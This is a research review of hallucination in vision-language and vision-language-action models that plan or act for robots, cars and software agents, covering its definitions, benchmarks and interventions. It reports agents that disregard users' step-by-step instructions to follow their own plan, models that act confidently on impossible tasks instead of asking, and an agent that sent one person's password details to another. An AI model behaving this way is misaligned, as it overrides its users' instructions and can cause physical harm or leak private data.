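# Reducing hallucination in decisions made by large vision-language models: where to intervene, from training data to inference

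## How a vision-language model makes a decision, and where it can be changed

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The large ones are built around a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. Much of the research on these models concerns captioning images and answering questions about them, but engineers now also use the models to plan for robots, cars and software agents. In these uses, the output is a decision, such as the next step of a plan, a lane change or an arm movement. The models sometimes hallucinate, which in a decision roughly means acting on things that are not there or choosing an action the machine cannot carry out.

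Suppose the owner of a household robot tells it to "put the knives in the dishwasher", but the kitchen has no dishwasher. The robot should report that. If it runs on a vision-language model, it may instead plan to open a dishwasher door, or carry the knives to a cupboard of about the right size and start loading it.

### From camera image to action

A vision encoder turns the grid of pixels from the robot's camera into numbers a language model can work with. Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into small square patches and compute a list of numbers (a vector) for each patch, taking the other patches into account. A 224 by 224 pixel image of the kitchen, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, becomes 256 vectors.

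The information those vectors preserve depends on how the encoder was trained. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes DINOv2 from encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images to text from the web, so they are good at recognizing what things are. DINOv2 learns from images alone and keeps the fine geometry a robot needs for gripping. OpenVLA, a well-known robot model, uses both SigLIP and DINOv2.

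The vectors then pass through a connector, a small network that converts them into the form in which the language model receives words. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common designs. A projection layer, as in LLaVA, converts the patch vectors directly. A query-based connector, such as the Q-Former, uses learned queries to extract information from the patches. A few models have no separate encoder; Fuyu-8B, for example, feeds image patches through a single linear layer. If the encoder or connector loses the detail that separates a dishwasher from a steel-fronted cupboard, later stages cannot recover it from that image.

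The language model receives the converted image and the instruction as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | image, instruction, tokens so far)

The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Suppose the plan so far reads "Pick up the knives. Open the". The model might give "dishwasher" a probability of 0.7 and "drawer" 0.2 (these numbers are invented). The 0.7 depends on the image, on the instruction, which has just mentioned a dishwasher, and on what the model has learned about which words tend to follow others. No part of this computation checks whether the room contains a dishwasher. Once "dishwasher" is in the sequence, every later token depends on it, so the plan is likely to include a later step such as "Pull out the rack".

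A vision-language-action model, or VLA, produces movements itself, rather than a text plan that something else must execute. Xu and colleagues describe two main ways to do this. In one, the designer divides each motor quantity, such as how far the hand moves to the left, into a fixed number of bins, and the model predicts a bin just as it would predict a word. In the other, a separate action head outputs continuous values, often using diffusion or flow matching to refine random numbers over several passes into a smooth stretch of movement. Continuous output gives smoother and more precise control but is harder to learn. Many VLAs also take in readings from the robot's body, such as joint angles and how far the gripper is open.

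Whatever its form, the trained rule that maps observations and an instruction to an action is a policy.

### Advising, planning and acting

Designers connect these models to machines in three ways.

The model can advise a separate planner. In a car, it may describe the scene or recommend slowing down, while conventional software computes the path. The advice can still do harm. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe how "ghost objects" that a model reports on the road can lead to phantom braking, where the car stops although nothing is in its way. SayCan (2022), an early robotics system from Google, roughly fits this pattern. A text-only language model rated how well each of the robot's skills suited the task. The system multiplied that rating by the estimated chance that the robot could execute the skill, and chose the skill with the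 highest product (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025, *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making*).

The model can also write a plan that other software carries out. PaLM-E, a 2023 model, places camera input alongside the words of the instruction and generates a sequence of steps. Other systems write the plan as program code. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its current Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a vision-language model that plans tasks lasting several minutes.

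A vision-language-action (VLA) model can instead output the actions end to end. DriveGPT4 does something close to this for cars, turning video into a low-level driving action and a stated reason for it.

The model's role in the system affects who or what can notice an error. If a model hallucinates a dishwasher while advising a separate planner, the planner's own map of the kitchen may reveal the error. If the model writes the plan itself, a person or a program can read the step "open the dishwasher" before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model (VLA) may produce no readable step, so the first visible sign of the error can be an arm reaching for the wrong cupboard.

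Working systems often combine planning and acting, partly because of speed. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model released in September 2026, can set gripper positions directly, but Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that it pauses for seconds before a movement. Helix 02, Figure AI's robot control system, splits the work into layers. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, one layer handles language and planning, a second connects sensors to joints 200 times a second, and a third makes fast balance corrections 1,000 times a second. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* describes a similar division in Google DeepMind's newest system, where a reasoning model plans from the instruction and camera video and a VLA issues the movement commands.

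How well a given model performs depends heavily on this wiring. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they must drive a robot's joints themselves, but complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. In a small experiment, a group named Robocurve gave Astra better control software for a pair of robot arms and left the model unchanged. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Astra then stood three bottles upright in 10 of 10 attempts, up from 5 of 10, and that the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is not many, but a robot's error rate can clearly change without a change in its model.

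### How the model learns

Training usually runs through four steps, though many models skip one of them.

In pretraining, the language model first learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. For each token, the training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. To add vision, developers then train the connector on pairs of images and captions from the web. In the common recipe that Bai and colleagues describe, the encoder and the language model stay fixed during this phase. The loss is generally the same, so training pushes the model to match the caption, whether or not the caption matches the image.

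Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples that each consist of an image, an instruction and a good response. This teaches it to do what someone asks instead of continuing a text.

The third step is preference or reinforcement learning. In the standard version, people rank alternative responses, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the vision-language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. In robotics, the reward can also depend on whether the task succeeded.

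Fine-tuning on demonstrations turns a vision-language model into a robot policy. A roboticist in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* says that somebody teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. The model learns to assign high probability to the operator's action, given the image and the instruction. An operator can't demonstrate an impossible task, such as loading a dishwasher that isn't there, so unless someone deliberately records refusals, the training data can consist entirely of instructions that the robot could follow.

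### Six stages where a designer can intervene

The whole chain from training data to executed action is the decision pipeline. A designer can change it at six stages:

1. **Training data.** Add kitchens without dishwashers, paired with the right response.
2. **Training objective.** Change what training rewards, for instance by making it costly to name an object that the image does not contain.
3. **Architecture.** Replace or rewire the encoder, the connector or the action head, so that more of the image and the instruction reaches the action.
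4. **Generation at inference.** Leave the trained network as it is and change how the system picks tokens from the probabilities. One method compares the model's predictions on the real image with its predictions on a blurred one.
5. **Outside information and checks.** Give the model an object detector's list of what is in the room, or have a program, a second model or a simulator approve each step before the robot moves.
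6. **Asking or refusing.** Let the robot say that it can't find a dishwasher, and ask where the knives should go.

Bai and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination in image description into data, model, training and inference, which correspond closely to the first four entries. Outside checks and the choice to ask a person matter more when the output is an action, because the model's output can be checked against a physical room and someone is usually there to ask. Unlike the other interventions, new data, a new objective or a new architecture generally require retraining, which a company that rents its model through an interface often cannot do.

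### How researchers measure the result

Two common measures, CHAIR and POPE, come from image description and don't involve actions. CHAIR is the share of the objects a model mentions that are absent from the image. If the robot's model says the kitchen contains a sink, a counter, knives and a dishwasher, and one of the four is absent, CHAIR is 25%. Lower is better, but a model can lower its score by mentioning less. If it mentions only the counter, it scores 0%. POPE measures accuracy on yes/no questions such as "Is there a dishwasher in the image?" If half the questions are about absent objects, a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

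Decisions are usually measured by task success rate, the share of attempts that end in the required state. On live Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved metal brackets from bins to trays with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. In a simulated test of nine general-purpose models, the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026).

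The two figures aren't comparable. The Mercedes-Benz robot did one repetitive job after weeks of additional training. The simulated robot had five practice episodes per task and then faced new rooms, lighting and layouts, with a separate controller keeping it upright. Success also depends on how the tester defines it. For the pour-over coffee task, Artificial Analysis required at least 150 ml of water to pass through the dripper and no more than 5% to spill. It also gives partial credit in its overall score, which is why Astra's is 71.0 and not 61.

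The simulated test is an example of closed-loop evaluation, in which the model's actions change what it sees next. Open-loop evaluation instead shows the model recorded scenes and compares its chosen action with the one in the recording, so a mistake doesn't affect the next frame. In a closed loop, a robot that walks to the wrong end of the kitchen must make its next decision from there. Small error rates also add up quickly. If each of twenty steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty succeed only 36% of the time. Robots' Last Exam, a simulated test from November 2026, shows a similar gap between separate tasks and whole workflows. The best model completed 46 of 80 separate tasks with prepared starting positions, but Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of nine models finished any of 16 whole workflows when it had to control a simulated robot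 body.

A success rate does not show why an attempt failed. One of the ten tasks in the Artificial Analysis test was to put a dish in a dishwasher, and across 90 episodes the nine models got five dishes into the rack. The dishwasher was present, and Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem, so many of those failures probably had more to do with grasping than with hallucination. In the kitchen with no dishwasher, the same criterion (the dish rests in the rack, with the robot's hands away from it) would give zero to both a robot that puts the dish in a cupboard and one that stops and asks.

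## What counts as a hallucination when the output is a decision

To score those two robots differently, a tester has to define hallucination. This is fairly easy for captions, because a caption that mentions a dishwasher is false if the picture has none. But a command like "open the dishwasher" isn't true or false, and a string of joint angles is even further from a statement. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle this, which classify some very ordinary robot mistakes differently.

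### Three definitions

The broadest definition comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who wanted a single one for question answering, captioning, planning and control. It uses four characteristics of an output. Compliance means that the output meets hard constraints. Desirability means that it tries to meet soft ones, which the developer measures with a cost or reward function. Relevancy means that its contents stay within a defined set of topics, and plausibility that its form resembles normal outputs for the task. A hallucination looks plausible but falls short on at least one of the other three:

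hallucination = plausible and (noncompliant or undesired or irrelevant)

The developer defines what each characteristic means. For a planner, compliance could mean that every sub-task is feasible, and desirability could mean that the plan maximizes expected return. An assistant fails on relevancy if it gives a pasta recipe when asked but then also recommends a song to cook to. The formula is a little stricter than its actual use, since a developer may also define only some of the four characteristics.

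Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, use a much narrower test. (This is a different Chakraborty, and the knives and the missing dishwasher are this team's example.) They start from grounding, the dependence of an output on what is actually in the image, the instruction and the world. Let O be the set of objects in the scene and S the set of states that objects can take. Then:

H = 1 if the output mentions an object not in O or a state not in S, and H = 0 otherwise

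The first condition describes object hallucination, the mention or use of an object that is not in the scene. The second is odder, because it says a model has hallucinated a state if its goal is for a chair to be "arranged" when chairs in the simulator can only be clean, free, grabbed or occupied. That looks more like a vocabulary mistake than a false belief about the chair.

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define hallucination by a robot's movements rather than its words. They suppose an infallible oracle, f(s, a), which equals 1 if taking action a from physical state s respects every physical and environmental constraint, and 0 if it doesn't. For a longer movement, the oracle also checks every intermediate state. An action hallucination is an action for which f(s, a) = 0, such as one that would drive the hand through a countertop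 or bend a joint past its limit. A plan hallucination is a sequence of actions that breaks a constraint at any point or doesn't end at the goal. The policies they study turn random noise into movement, so the same robot in the same position may hallucinate on one draw and not on the next. They therefore work with the probability of hallucination, and prove that some common designs cannot reduce it to zero.

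Their main results assume that the policy has perfect information about the physical state. They also concentrate on tasks that some sequence of actions can solve, which leaves out the kitchen with no dishwasher. So their definition mostly covers what a body can do in a room that the model knows perfectly. It overlaps surprisingly little with HEAL's, which covers what a model takes to be in the room.

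### Mistakes, disobedience and bad luck

Most people wouldn't call every bad decision a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to distinguish the two by treating an action as a set of implied claims. The tester first specifies a reference world that defines what is true, the part of that world the model could observe, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output is a hallucination if it implies at least one claim that is false in the reference world.

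Liu and colleagues give the example of a software agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click a "Submit" button, it is hallucinating, because its action implies that such a button exists. If it reads both buttons correctly but presses "Cancel", thinking this will complete the payment form, they would call that a planning error, provided its other beliefs about the page are also correct. If it understands the page but ignores the goal, it has failed to follow instructions. They also distinguish incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded confidence.

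All this depends on what the model believed, which is hard to determine. If an agent writes out its reasoning, the tester can use that as evidence, though the stated reason may not be the one that produced the action. A vision-language-action (VLA) model usually doesn't provide any reasoning to examine.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for software agents. It defines hallucinated actions as wrong actions that rest on fabricated or misperceived context, so an agent that opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software is wrong but not hallucinating. It counts actions that violate the task instruction as hallucinations, which Liu and colleagues do not. *HalluClear* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, also has a category for these violations. Agents trained specially for such interfaces often disregard step-by-step instructions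 and follow their own plan. Whether ignoring an instruction counts as hallucination is therefore partly a matter of convention, and two published hallucination rates can differ for that reason alone.

The main problem with Soh and Lim's definition of plan hallucination is that it includes failures caused by bad luck. If a sound plan fails because a wet plate slips out of the gripper, the sequence has not ended in the goal, so it is a plan hallucination. Their extension to random outcomes adds the chance of a slip to the probability of hallucination. In the simulated humanoid test described earlier, 85 of 90 attempts to put a dish in a dishwasher failed. If the task was solvable, all 85 were plan hallucinations under this definition, including every fumbled grasp, so "plan failure" would be a less misleading name.

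### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the three definitions to six cases.

| Case | Four characteristics | Objects and states in the scene | Physical validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot puts the knives in a suitable drawer "because there is a child in the room". There is no child. | Only if the developer sets constraints on stated reasons | Yes, if the reason is part of the output | No |
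| Told to put away the knives, the robot puts away the plates. | Yes | No | Action: no. Plan: yes |
| Told to start a washing machine that isn't there, the robot turns on the shower. | Yes | No | Action: no. Plan: outside the main analysis, because the task is unsolvable |
| The robot closes its gripper on air where a bottle used to stand. | Yes | No test possible without named objects | Action: no. Plan: outside the main analysis if the bottle is gone |
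| The plan is sound, but a plate slips. | Not if the developer scores only the plan | No | Action: no. Plan: yes |
| The plan refers to a "washer" as a "washing machine". | Only if exact names are a constraint | Yes | No |

The hallucinated child is worth catching even though the knives end up in the right place, because the same false belief could make the robot refuse to turn on the stove an hour later. Neither a physical check on the movement nor a success rate can reveal that belief.

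VLAs probably often take feasible actions that ignore the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), testers replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot moved almost exactly as before. This policy seems to have learned a visual shortcut, choosing actions from the image alone, so it's hard to say that it misread the instruction.

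The shower example comes from the HEAL experiments. The scene contained a bathroom and a shower, the instruction was to turn on the washing machine, and the model set the goal of turning on the shower. The shower exists and can be "on", so H = 0. In another case, the instruction was to pick up and stroke a cat. The model correctly wrote that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, but then set a goal of picking up some clothes. HEAL presents these as planning failures without hallucination. That is consistent, but it means that a hallucination rate alone can make a model look good even when it turns on a shower instead of a washing machine. The rate needs to be reported alongside how often the model declined to plan.

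The object check also works only when the output names objects. When testers in *LIBERO-PRO* removed the bottle of salad dressing, the VLA still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on air. It had named no object to check, and the motion was physically possible, so a physics check would miss the error too.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares two runs of the same robot from the same starting position, one with a sensible instruction and one with the instruction altered to make the task impossible. The altered instruction might name an absent object, misdescribe where something is or ask for two incompatible things. An instruction that assumes something untrue of the scene, such as the presence of an absent object, is called a false-premise instruction. The study tested eight vision-language-action models on 1,413 conflicts, each with and without an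 added prompt to check the premises first. Every model completed the original goal less often when the instruction was altered, by at least 17.3 percentage points and by as much as 56.2 for OpenVLA.

In the failed runs, the arm often kept heading for the original target, and its first 20 actions stayed close to those of the normal run, with a mean similarity above 0.65 for every model. Hou and colleagues call this Failed Persistence. A tester who recorded only success would miss it and might conclude that the robots had noticed the problem. Adding a prompt to check the premises didn't reliably help, and some models did worse on valid tasks with it. Hou and colleagues' comparison shows persistence in behaviour, and they make no claim about whether a model recognized the conflict internally.

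The four-characteristic definition covers most of the table. It excludes gibberish, because gibberish isn't plausible, and good plans, including those that fail through bad luck, but little else. Read literally, it counts a plan that crosses the kitchen twice when once would do as a hallucination, because the plan falls short of the maximum return. An unnecessary question to the owner counts for the same reason. Under this reading, "hallucination" means something like "a mistake that looks plausible".

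Chakraborty and colleagues offer a template that a developer can make as narrow as the job requires. If the only constraint is that every mentioned object must be in the scene, the result is close to HEAL's object check. If the only constraint is the physical oracle, the result is roughly Soh and Lim's action hallucination. But two teams that choose different constraints can both report a 5% hallucination rate while counting different things.

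### Planning with objects that are not there

HEAL is the most direct experiment on hallucinated plans. Each prompt gives a model a task description and a list of the objects in the scene with their possible states. The model must translate the task into formal goals, for example that the soap is inside the washing machine and the washing machine is on. Other software would then work out the actions. The researchers took prompts from an existing benchmark and introduced four kinds of mismatch between scene and task:

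- They added an absent object to the task description, as in "Be sure not to bump into the printer".
- They removed an object that the task needs from the scene.
- They replaced object names in the scene with synonyms, so that soap became detergent.
- They swapped the whole scene for an unrelated one, so that a model had to put soap in a washing machine with only a table and a plate available.

The original plan is still right in the first and third cases, while the right answer in the second and fourth is no plan. There were 2,574 prompts in total, 1,596 in the household simulator VirtualHome and 978 in another simulator, BEHAVIOR. The team ran 12 models, one of them both with and without its "thinking" mode.

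Most of these models received a correct text description of the scene and no image. The main results therefore concern language models that had an accurate list of the room's contents but based their plans on something else. These results provide little evidence about misperception.

The figures below are CHAIR scores, the percentage of mentioned objects that are absent. All columns are for VirtualHome except the last.

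| Model | Unaltered | Absent object added | Needed object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene | Unrelated scene, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B | 19.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 14B | 5.6 | 28.2 | 33.4 | 14.6 | 56.5 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.6 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 | 63.1 |
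| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6 | 6.3 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 48.2 | 32.0 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
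| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

With an unrelated scene in VirtualHome, the eight open models (those whose weights anyone can download) score from 37.6% to 57.1%, where lower is better. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model in the table, scores 6.0%. In BEHAVIOR, the open models score from 17.8% to 73.1%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores zero. Openness probably doesn't explain the difference, because two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash's successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as badly as Llama 3.3 70B in VirtualHome.

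Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on the unrelated scenes with thinking on than off. The written reasoning of the two DeepSeek-R1 models suggests how that can happen. One wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list but that the task implied one, and included it.

The HEAL paper summarizes the effect as hallucination rates up to 40 times those on the unaltered prompts, but some ratios in its results are larger. For example, Qwen 14B's rate in BEHAVIOR rises from 0.41% to 63.1%, a more than 150-fold increase. Such multiples are large mostly because the starting rates were close to zero, so the percentages are the better guide.

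Some of what the study counts as hallucination is fairly harmless. When asked to put books on a shelf without bumping into a nonexistent printer, one model set the goal of not touching the printer, which a robot would satisfy automatically. The study also counts synonyms, such as "bucket" when the object list has "pail". Most people wouldn't call that a hallucination, although a program that looks up objects by name might still crash. Synonyms account for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst score.

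This excuse doesn't apply to the unrelated scenes, where every output should have been a refusal or an empty plan. Among the VirtualHome outputs with no hallucination, refusals and empty plans made up 73.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17.3% for Mistral Large. The rest were plans built from whatever the room contained, like the one with the shower. When only a needed object was missing, none of the five models exceeded 20.1%.

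A small additional test used images, with three open vision-language models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and only the added-object prompts. It measured the share of planted objects that appeared in the plan. The researchers call this measure POPE, but in their version lower is better. With an image alone, the models included 31.8%, 46.9% and 36.7% of the planted objects. With the text description alone, they included slightly fewer (30.3%, 41.5% and 33.0%), and with both, the shares fell to 24.4%, 36.4% and 24.1%. Having both clearly helps, but the text came straight from the simulator and contained no errors. A real robot would have to get its text from an object detector, which makes mistakes.

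The team also had three small open models correct their own answers. In one version, the feedback was only that the answer was inconsistent with the scene. In the other, the feedback named the absent objects. Naming them almost eliminated the errors in the added-object cases. The share of planted objects in the plan fell from 81.0% to 5.3% for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.5% to zero for Llama 3 8B.

Feedback that named the absent objects worked much less well when the scene was unrelated to the task. Gemma's share fell from 66.8% to 34.7% and Qwen 14B's from 70.7% to 42.4%, compared with 60.6% and 55.4% after the vaguer feedback. About four in ten of the absent objects were still in Qwen's plan even after it was told the scene did not contain them. A plausible reason is that a model can drop the printer and still shelve the books, but it can't do laundry without a washing machine, so it can only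 decline. This kind of feedback also requires a person or system that already knows what is in the room.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun HEAL on models from 2026. The closest test is RoboAbstention, which Yeke, Temirel and colleagues built from 1,250 images in robotics datasets (*The Yes-Man Syndrome*, 2026). It measures whether a model abstains, meaning that it refuses, reports a problem or asks a person instead of acting. A robot should not simply carry out any of the 6,069 instructions, and 1,250 of them, such as "Give me the rubber duck", involve an object that isn't there.

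Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 75.2% of those 1,250 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 59.4%, Llama 4 Maverick on 47.7%, the robotics planner Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 on 31.7%, Qwen 3.5 27B on 23.2% and GPT-5.4 on 10.4%. Claude's figure may be too high, because the researchers used the same model to pick the absent objects when they built the test. Developers have since released stronger models, but these results give no sign that the problem was fading by the spring of 2026, and the model that did best dates from 2025.

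But a model can fail to abstain without hallucinating. Yeke and colleagues had another model sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. The largest group was 964 arbitrary choices, as when a robot picks one of several wooden blocks without asking which. GPT-5.4 invented the target outright in 430 cases, about 8% of all its failures.

The prompt also affects how often models abstain. The standard prompt asks the model to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding a policy that permits abstaining raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. If the models had mostly failed to see that the duck was missing, permission to decline should not have helped this much. Much of the problem looks more like what Liu and colleagues call an incentive error. These gains may overstate the practical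 benefit, though, because a model that refused every instruction would score 100% on this benchmark.

### Software agents

Agents that operate websites and office software make similar mistakes. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to message two people about their passwords. It wrote to Mike, then tried to open the chat with Mark. The click failed and the page still showed Mike's chat, but the agent carried on as if it had switched and sent Mark's information to Mike. The agent was wrong about what its last action had done, and a check for nonexistent objects would have missed the error because everything the agent used was on the page.

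Zhang and colleagues classify hallucinated actions by what they are unfaithful to: the task instruction, the interaction history, or the current state of the environment. To make the errors repeatable, they paused agents just before a decision likely to trigger hallucination and gave the same snapshots, mostly as text, to a range of models from 2024 and 2025. Excluding two DeepSeek models with incomplete runs, overall hallucination rates ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Rates varied more across situations than across models. GPT-4o, for example, hallucinated in 59.3% of snapshots with an unachievable goal and in none of those with a distracting pop-up.

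The researchers chose risky snapshots, so these rates don't estimate how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use. The rates are also somewhat rough, because the grader, the language model o4-mini, agreed with human graders on about 76% of a 160-case sample.

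## Whether a more accurate description produces a better decision

Researchers test most methods for reducing hallucination on captions and questions about images, and then often recommend them for cars and robots. That recommendation relies on an argument with three premises:

1. The method reduces false statements about images.
2. The decision depends on those statements.
3. The statements that improve are ones the decision needs.

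A method that reduces hallucination should improve decisions if it makes the model's descriptions more accurate, the decisions draw on those descriptions, and the corrected errors are relevant to the decisions. Many methods lower CHAIR scores or raise POPE accuracy, so the first condition is often fairly safe to assume. The other two get much less attention. Suppose a method stops a household robot's model from describing a kettle that isn't there. This helps the robot put away the knives only if its plan draws on the description and the kettle is relevant to that task.

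### Driving advice without an image

Removing the image is a simple way to check whether a model's answer depends on what it sees. Xie, Kong and colleagues did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (ICCV 2025) with DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about perception (what is that car doing?), prediction, planning (what should our car do?) and behavior (how is our car moving?). They tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, motion blur and a crashed camera, and no visual information.

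The table shows seven of the models. Perception is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. Planning is a score out of 100 from another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which graded the answers against a rubric.

| Model | Perception, clean image | Perception, no image | Planning, clean image | Planning, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 31.9 | 46.3 |
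| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0 | 34.5 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 60.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 61.3 | 53.4 |

Four of the seven models did about as well on perception without an image as with one. People scored 93.3% on the same kind of question with clean images, but far lower with corrupted ones.

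The models could guess because the questions contained clues. A typical question asks whether the object at position (480, 520) in the front camera is going ahead, turning left or turning right. Something near the middle of the front view is probably a car going ahead. In the dataset behind DriveBench, "Going Ahead" was the right answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behavior. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "Going Ahead" whatever the image showed.

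A method that helps a model read an image can't improve an answer that would be the same without the image. This is a problem for the second premise, although the evidence is uneven. Without images, Qwen2-VL 72B's perception accuracy fell by more than half, but its planning score fell only from 61.3 to 53.4. Although the two scales aren't directly comparable, the model seems to have lost most of its ability to say what nearby cars were doing while still giving respectable advice about what to do.

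This may be because the advice depended little on the scene, or because the grader gave credit for advice that suits almost any road, such as slowing down and keeping a safe distance. In either case, a good planning score on a test like this is weak evidence that the model based its plan on the visual input.

DriveBench has important limits. A model could have the same accuracy with and without the image but get different questions right. The models tested are also old now, and they answered separate questions instead of driving, so the benchmark can't show whether a wrong answer about a pedestrian would have changed how a car moved.

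### Changing the reasoning before the action

Many vision-language-action (VLA) models write reasoning before they act, often a description of the scene followed by a conclusion. A more direct test is to change this text and check whether the action changes, as it should if the action depends on the text.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the carmaker Li Auto in which researchers let a model read the normal image and instruction but replaced its reasoning before it answered. In one task, the model had to navigate underground car parks, for example by deciding which way to turn for the exit. In the other, it had to output five waypoints leading to a target, such as a parked silver SUV.

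In one version, they inserted the same text whatever the image showed. For the car parks, this text described a right-turn exit sign and ended with "turn right". In another, they kept the model's own reasoning but swapped the directions in its conclusion, so the text might correctly describe a left-turn sign for the elevator but end with "turn right".

The table also includes two models that the team trained differently, one with no reasoning and one that gives its decision before its explanation. Navigation F1 combines precision and recall, with 100 as a perfect score. Path error is the average distance between the predicted waypoints and the correct ones.

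| Reasoning | Navigation F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, before the action | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
| Fixed text about another scene | 11.84 | 2.00 m |
| The model's own, with directions swapped | 16.80 | 1.88 m |
| None | 73.49 | 1.82 m |
| Written after the action | 74.50 | 1.80 m |

The navigation decision depended heavily on the conclusion in the text. When that conclusion was wrong, a correct description of the scene barely improved the decision. Methods that reduce hallucination in captions correct the description. To support the second premise properly, the researchers would have had to insert a false object into the description and let the model draw its own conclusion. They did this in neither version.

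The waypoints depended much less on the text. Even when the inserted text described the wrong scene, the average error rose by only 17 cm. Swapping directions had even less effect, partly because fewer of the path explanations contained words like "left" and "right". Lin and colleagues also measured how far the log-probability of the correct decision fell when they blanked out either the reasoning or the image. For navigation, it fell by 1.81 without the reasoning and 0.25 without the image. For waypoints, it fell by 0.09 without the reasoning and 0.48 without the image.

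Removing the reasoning slightly improved navigation. Writing it after the action improved navigation a bit more, but the training also differed, so the order may not explain the whole gain. Another model, trained on both orders, allows a cleaner comparison because the weights are the same. It scored 71.71 when the reasoning came first and 74.04 when the action came first.

Reasoning can still help. A weaker version of the navigation model improved from 63.73 to 68.89 when it reasoned first. On 90 simulated robot tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 62.0% of the time without reasoning, 67.1% when it reasoned first, and 69.2% when it explained its actions afterwards. The explanations seem to help during training even when they come too late to affect the action.

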